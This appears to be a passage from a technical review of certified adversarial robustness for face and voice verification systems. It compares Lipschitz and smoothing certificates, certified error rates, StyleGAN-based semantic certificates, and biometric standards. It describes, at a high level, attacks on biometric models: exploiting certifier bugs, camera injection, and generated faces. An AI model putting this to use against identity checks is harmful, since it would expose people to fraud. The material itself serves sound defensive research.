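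| Score | Decision | Lipschitz radius, r = 0.5 | Lipschitz radius, r = 5 | Voting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Match | 0.17 | 1.66 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | Match | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | No match | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| 0.00 | No match | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The Lipschitz network needs feature vectors of length 2.5 or more to match the vote in all four cases. This comparison favors the Lipschitz network because it assumes both systems produce the same scores. In practice, with a less accurate network, more of the genuine users score near or below the threshold, where the certified radius is small or the decision is wrong.

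Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, but a programming or rounding error can still make them wrong. Many implementations use an iterative method to estimate how far a layer can stretch a vector, and the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, it underestimates the Lipschitz constant and reports a radius that is too large. For example, if the system assumes a constant of 1 but the true value is 1.1, a reported radius of 1.71 should be 1.55.

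Brau and colleagues cite researchers who found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a well-known method for certifying classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct. Methods that approach the Lipschitz constant from above avoid underestimating it, but the program must also account for rounding in the network's own calculations.

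Accuracy may be a stronger reason to prefer smoothing, which lets a developer start from an accurate existing network. Korzh and colleagues' smoothed ECAPA-TDNN still had an equal error rate below 1%, although its certified radii were tiny. A Lipschitz face network has to reach comparable accuracy without standard attention layers and without ever placing two embeddings farther apart than their input images.

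## What a certificate leaves unprotected in a recognition system

A certified radius applies to one pair of inputs, but a bank that checks faces or voices needs a figure for the whole system. That figure is how often attackers who can make changes up to a given size could get a stranger accepted or a customer turned away.

### Certified error rates

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that no attack of size up to ε can push a classifier's accuracy below its certified accuracy at ε. The proof assumes that a change of this size never alters the right answer, and that inputs with different right answers are at least 2ε apart.

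The same reasoning works for verification if we apply it separately to each kind of pair:

- The certified false match rate at ε is the share of different-person pairs that the system either accepts, or rejects with a certified radius of ε or less.
- The certified false non-match rate at ε is the share of same-person pairs that the system either rejects, or accepts with a certified radius of ε or less.

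Both rates are upper bounds on the actual error rates for the test pairs under any change of size up to ε. Yang, Liu and colleagues follow the same idea in perceptual hashing, where they report separate figures for evasion and collision.

The earlier hypothetical test with ten pairs of each kind shows why one combined number is not enough. Suppose a change of size ε can move any score by at most 0.10.

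| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Certified FMR | Certified FNMR | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 65% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 65% |

Certified accuracy is 65% at thresholds of both 0.20 and 0.50, but an attacker might get 60% of strangers accepted at 0.20 and only 10% at 0.50.

Certified accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. Two photographs of each of 1,000 people give 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,998,000 different-person pairs. On that test set, a system that rejected every pair would have a certified accuracy of 99.95%.

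Measuring a low certified false match rate takes many pairs. *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026) cites a requirement from NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, for a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The paper notes that Labeled Faces in the Wild has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so a system that just meets the requirement would produce fewer than one false match on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a certified rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent pairs, all correctly rejected and certified. Certifying that many pairs with DualShield's procedure takes about 306 million runs of the network. Each certificate's failure probability also has to be well below 1 in 10,000, because at the usual 0.1%, wrong certificates alone could occur at ten times the target rate.

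Certified robustness measured on one model may not carry over to a retrained version or to other people. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that networks that differ only in their random starting point can differ in certified robustness by more than most published improvements. Networks that did better than average on one test set did not always do so on a second. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness on inputs very different from the test data. Certified accuracy measured on celebrity photographs may therefore overstate robustness on customers' selfies.

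### More people, more chances

In open-set identification, each template gives a stranger another chance of a false match. If each comparison has a false match rate p and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 people enrolled, this is about 9.5%. If p is replaced by the certified false match rate, the formula gives the share of strangers without a certified rejection. The last column below assumes that the certified false match rate at some ε is ten times the ordinary rate.

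| People enrolled | Some false match, ordinary rate 1 in 10,000 | No certified rejection, certified rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

N × p is still an upper limit even if the comparisons are not independent. With 1,000 people, that limit is 10% for the ordinary rate. For at most 1% of strangers to lack a certified rejection in a gallery of that size, the certified rate for a single comparison would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

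Real comparisons are far from independent. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 faces while increasing the number of identities from 5,000 to one million. The share of faces that the models still recognised fell from around 85% to around 70%. Failures therefore roughly doubled when the gallery became 200 times larger. If the comparisons had been independent, the models would have failed on almost every face. The test had no match threshold, so it measured how often known people were given the wrong name, not how often strangers were accepted.

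### The next photograph

A certificate covers only one photograph or recording, and the next one of the same person usually lies outside its radius. Brightening a 112 by 112 colour photograph by 13 of the 256 levels moves it an L2 distance of about 10, while the certified radius in the earlier Lipschitz example was only 1.71. Turning the head or putting on glasses usually changes many pixels by much more than 13 levels. The system can compute a new certificate for each new photograph, but a certificate for one photograph does not guarantee that a phone will recognise its owner in the next.

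Cloned voices and generated faces are also new inputs, so a limit on changes does not restrict them. If a generated face scores well above the threshold, the system can even certify the match. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that generated faces outside any norm bound often fooled Paik and colleagues' certified model. They also found that models trained on attacked images resisted these faces but accepted far fewer genuine pairs.

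### Pose, age and glasses

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies meaningful changes to an image directly, by limiting a transformation's settings, such as the angle of rotation, instead of the difference between pixels. It applies random transformations to the image and combines the classifier's answers. The proof is simplest for changes such as blur, because blurring an image twice is equivalent to blurring it once with a stronger setting. Rotation is harder because rotated pixels fall between the positions of the original grid, so the computer has to estimate the values in between. Two rotations therefore do not exactly equal one, and the proof needs a separate bound on this error.

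On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. *General Lipschitz* (Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2024) develops certificates for combinations of changes such as blur, shifts and gamma correction, which alters brightness unevenly.

Both methods are for classifiers, but matching a photograph against a fixed template is also a choice between two labels, match or no match. A developer could therefore adapt the methods to certify that a photograph still matches after someone tilts it. Turning the head is a different problem, because it brings into view parts of the face that the original photograph does not show.

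Pérez and colleagues used an image generator, StyleGAN, to produce such changes. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. Moving the code in certain directions mainly changes one attribute. Pérez and colleagues used five directions and set a limit for each by inspecting many generated faces and judging whether they still showed the same person. The limits were 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. If δᵢ is the change in attribute i and εᵢ its limit, a combined change has to satisfy

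Σ (δᵢ/εᵢ)² ≤ 1

An attacker could use 60% of the limit for pose together with 80% of the limit for eyeglasses, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

For the certificate, they treated each generated person as a class. Their smoothed system adds random noise to the five attributes, generates the altered faces and averages the face model's predictions. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a radius measured in attribute changes. They certified 500 people with 10,000 samples each.

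The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace, and 0.58 and 0.53 for two versions of FaceNet. A ball needs a radius of 0.8 to contain every change within the limits, because the smile alone can change by that much. Noise shaped to match the limits gave smaller certified regions on average. Pérez and colleagues call the certified accuracy within their limits "remarkably low". Their conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the models goes too far, since a missing certificate does not prove that a harmful change exists.

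The attacks were an unreliable guide to the model's robustness. One attack fooled ArcFace on about 755 of 5,000 faces within the allowed limits. Another, which searched for the smallest harmful change and tried ten target identities per face, found only three cases within the same limits. Running only the second attack would have made the model seem almost perfectly robust.

The certificate depends heavily on the generator. The smoothed system takes a latent code as input, but a camera produces pixels. To certify a real photograph, a developer would first have to find a code that reproduces it, and the proof would not cover the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN can produce visual flaws, that its training data are probably biased and that its directions do not separate attributes cleanly. The limits also depend on human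 judgement about when an altered face no longer shows the same person.

Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally specify whether two images have the same meaning. They warn against certificates that rely on a second model to judge this, because an attacker could fool that model too. Pérez and colleagues' generator has a similar role, since it determines which images count as variants of one person under the guarantee.

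Voting on "match" or "no match" against one template would remove the need for a fixed list of people, but the certificate would still depend on the generator.

Other researchers rely on testing. *OODFace* (2024) measures how well 19 face models and three commercial services perform under 30 kinds of image corruption and appearance change. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) provides ready-made altered images, including faces with accessories, so developers can test a system without running new attacks. These tests cover more realistic changes than the certificates do, but they don't guarantee robustness.

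### The dispute over security

Certificates cover so few kinds of change that some researchers question whether they make systems safer. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object to the common description of a certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can check that the original input is clean. Operators of a system in use can do neither, so a certificate only rules out nearby inputs to which the system would give a different answer. An altered input that has already fooled the system can also have a certificate.

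A classifier that gives the same answer with probability 0.75 for every input certifies every input, but its certificates are useless. The hash that matched every unrelated pair in Sun, Kim and colleagues' tests comes close to this extreme.

Certificates may also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to trusted people. In face verification, the radius can reveal how far a score is from the threshold, and attackers have already reconstructed faces from similarity scores.

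Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" leads operators to neglect other protections, a result they call security theatre. They accept that partial protection is still an improvement but think misplaced confidence is likely. Bugs such as those in GloRo's code add to the risk. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how someone could exploit one of these bugs by publishing a model with small weights, so that users believe the model is much more robust than it is.

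Mangal and colleagues argued two years earlier that bounded guarantees are worth having. They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems. Within the stated limit, a certificate also ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the previous defence.

Checking the certificate of every input answers part of the later objection. The system gives an answer only if the certified radius is at least ε. If an attacker has changed the input by less than ε, the original lies inside the certified region and must have the same answer. For verification, this means that a stranger's altered photograph can pass only if the unaltered one would have passed too.

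In the invented test with a threshold of 0.35, this rule accepts only scores of about 0.45 or more. An attacker could then get at most 20% of strangers accepted, the same as the ordinary false match rate, instead of 30%. But the system would reject 30% of unaltered genuine pairs instead of 20%, and evasion would become easier, because an attacker could get up to 50% of genuine pairs rejected instead of 30%. The operator can use the certificate to work out how far to raise the threshold to offset an attack of a given size.

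Certification researchers have started to evaluate certificates on inputs that are already altered. *MRCert* (2026), which deals with attacks confined to a small patch of an image, reports separate certification rates for clean and altered images.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the decision cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius. A certificate's value therefore depends on whether attackers have a reason to stay within that radius. A passport applicant whose photograph an official will inspect has some reason to keep the changes small, although even invisible changes can exceed today's certified radii. Someone who sends an image to an unattended app can submit any image, including a generated face. The certificate still blocks one class of attacks there, but the attacker may have an easier alternative, which makes Cullen and colleagues' warning especially relevant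 to remote identity checks.

### Standards and public evaluations

No major biometric standard appears to require a robustness certificate. The FIDO Alliance certifies products by testing them, not by mathematical proof. Its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) covers false rejects, false accepts and presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake such as a photograph or mask. A 2017 draft set a minimum of 245 test subjects, according to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025). Those subjects form 29,890 different-person pairs, close to the 30,000 needed to check a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. However, the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them.

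NIST's digital identity guidelines have become stricter about errors and attacks. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported in 2023 that a draft lowered the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the current version also has requirements for detecting injection attacks, in which someone replaces the live camera or microphone signal with a digital image or recording.

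Injection, which feeds an image into the system without using the camera, is the most direct way to deliver the exact pixel changes that certificates cover, since photographing a print would alter every pixel value. It also works for generated faces, so detecting injection can protect against both altered images and generated ones.

Public evaluations also rely on measurement. NIST's face recognition tests measure error rates on photographs, and the 2025 competition on adversarial attacks measured how often particular attacks succeeded. Neither gives an operator a certified false match rate for comparing products.
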